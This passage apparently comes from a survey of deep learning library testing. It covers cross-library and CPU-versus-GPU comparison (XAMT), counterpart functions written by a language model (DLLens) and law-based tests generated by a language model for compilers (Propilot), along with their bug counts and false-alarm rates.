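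The authors report a false alarm rate of 1.9%, mostly from random number generators and uncaught error messages such as "out of memory". The rate is low partly because they count some debatable differences as bugs. For example, the inverse cosine of a number outside the range −1 to 1 is not a real number, and for such an input TensorFlow returned −2,147,483,648 and PyTorch returned NaN. TensorFlow's result is less helpful, but a tester can call it a defect only if it contradicts the documentation. The authors also describe an operation that computes a·b/N on the CPU and a/N·b on the GPU, and concede that this may not be an error. When a, b and N all equal 10³⁰, the CPU calculation overflows to infinity in float32 and the GPU calculation gives 10³⁰.

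XAMT, a tool by Duan and colleagues, compares functions from seven libraries without converters. It matches them by name, using a list of aliases such as `clamp` and `clip_by_value`, runs each pair on one ordinary input, and keeps the pairs whose outputs agree. Of 20,202 pairs, 11,591 passed, leaving 676 groups containing 2,563 functions. XAMT tested each group for a minute, on inputs that included infinities, NaNs and values near the limits of each operation.

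In 184 of the rejected pairs, both functions ran but returned different results. Duan and colleagues examined all of them and found no evidence of a bug. Some functions had different default settings or accepted different inputs, some were not true counterparts, and some differed only by rounding. Filtering out such pairs reduced the number of suspicious results from 194 to 109. The 72 cases they reported had also passed a manual review, and 41 of them are still pending.

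### Counterparts written by a language model

Many functions have no ready-made counterpart in another library. According to Li, Li and colleagues, model converters cover only 304 of TensorFlow's 3,249 functions. Their tool, DLLens, asks a language model to write the missing counterpart using another library. For `is_non_decreasing`, the model wrote a PyTorch function that sorts the list and checks whether the order changed. This function returned "false" for (10, 9), which exposed the bug.

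DLLens runs each counterpart on varied inputs and sends any errors or mismatches back to the model, which gets up to five attempts to correct them. It produced accepted counterparts for 1,401 TensorFlow and PyTorch functions at a cost of about $20.

Of 100 of these checked by hand, 81 fully matched the original function and 19 matched it only for some inputs. One TensorFlow function counts how often each whole number occurs in a list, up to a given size. For the list (1, 2, 2, 3) and a size of 1, it correctly returned one count, for the number 0. Its counterpart ignored the size and returned four counts.

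In a trial on 200 functions, DLLens found 15 bugs, 12 of them by comparison with counterparts. It also raised 46 false alarms: 24 from imperfect counterparts, 14 from different treatment of special values and 8 from different precision. Sorting them out took more than three hours. These false alarms occurred even though DLLens accepts differences of up to 0.1, a loose tolerance that would hide small faults.

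Across the whole project, developers confirmed 59 of 71 reported bugs and rejected 12. In one rejected report, PyTorch returned 1 and TensorFlow returned NaN for the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), of an infinite complex number. TensorFlow's developers said the NaN was intended.

### Laws that need no second implementation

A tester can also check whether an operator obeys a mathematical law. Each row that `normalise_rows` returns should add up to 1, but the first row of the faulty output adds up to 0.93. Similarly, a list and its reverse can both be non-decreasing only if all the numbers are equal, but TensorFlow's faulty function returned "true" for both (10, 9) and (9, 10). Both checks need only one device. If the CPU and GPU disagree and only one of them breaks a law, that one is wrong.

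Qiu and colleagues used laws to test three deep learning compilers, not to compare a CPU with a GPU. Their tool, Propilot, gives a language model 16 templates, each with a law or other check and the conditions under which it holds. For example, √(x·x) = x holds only when x is not negative. The model chooses an operator and writes the test, which a second model reviews.

One test used average pooling, which treats each channel of an image separately, so pooling five channels together should give the same result as pooling them in separate groups of two and three. Instead, one output was 6.17 when the channels were pooled together and 3.92 when they were split. Another test applied `SpaceToDepth`, which rearranges pixels into channels, and then the operator that reverses it. With two channels, the pixels came back in the wrong order, a fault that a test with one channel would not have revealed.

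Propilot found 96 separate faults, 25 of which gave wrong results without reporting an error. Its tests raised 457 alarms across six language models and three compilers. Of these, 322 came from faults, 62 came from inaccurate but mathematically correct formulas, and 73 (16%) were false. At least 46 of the false alarms came from inputs that a compiler had explicitly declared unsupported. Others came from wrong expected outputs.

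An algebraic law rarely defines an operator completely, so a faulty operator can still satisfy it. Qiu and colleagues also tested Propilot on 161 deliberately chosen faulty versions of TVM, including one in which `maximum` returned the smaller number. This version still satisfies max(x, y) = max(y, x) and max(x, x) = x, but comparing it with NumPy on the inputs 1 and 2 reveals the fault. Propilot detected 100 of the 161 versions, and comparison with reference outputs detected 85 of those 100. An algebraic check caught one fault that the reference comparison missed, in which addition slightly enlarged its first number before adding the second.
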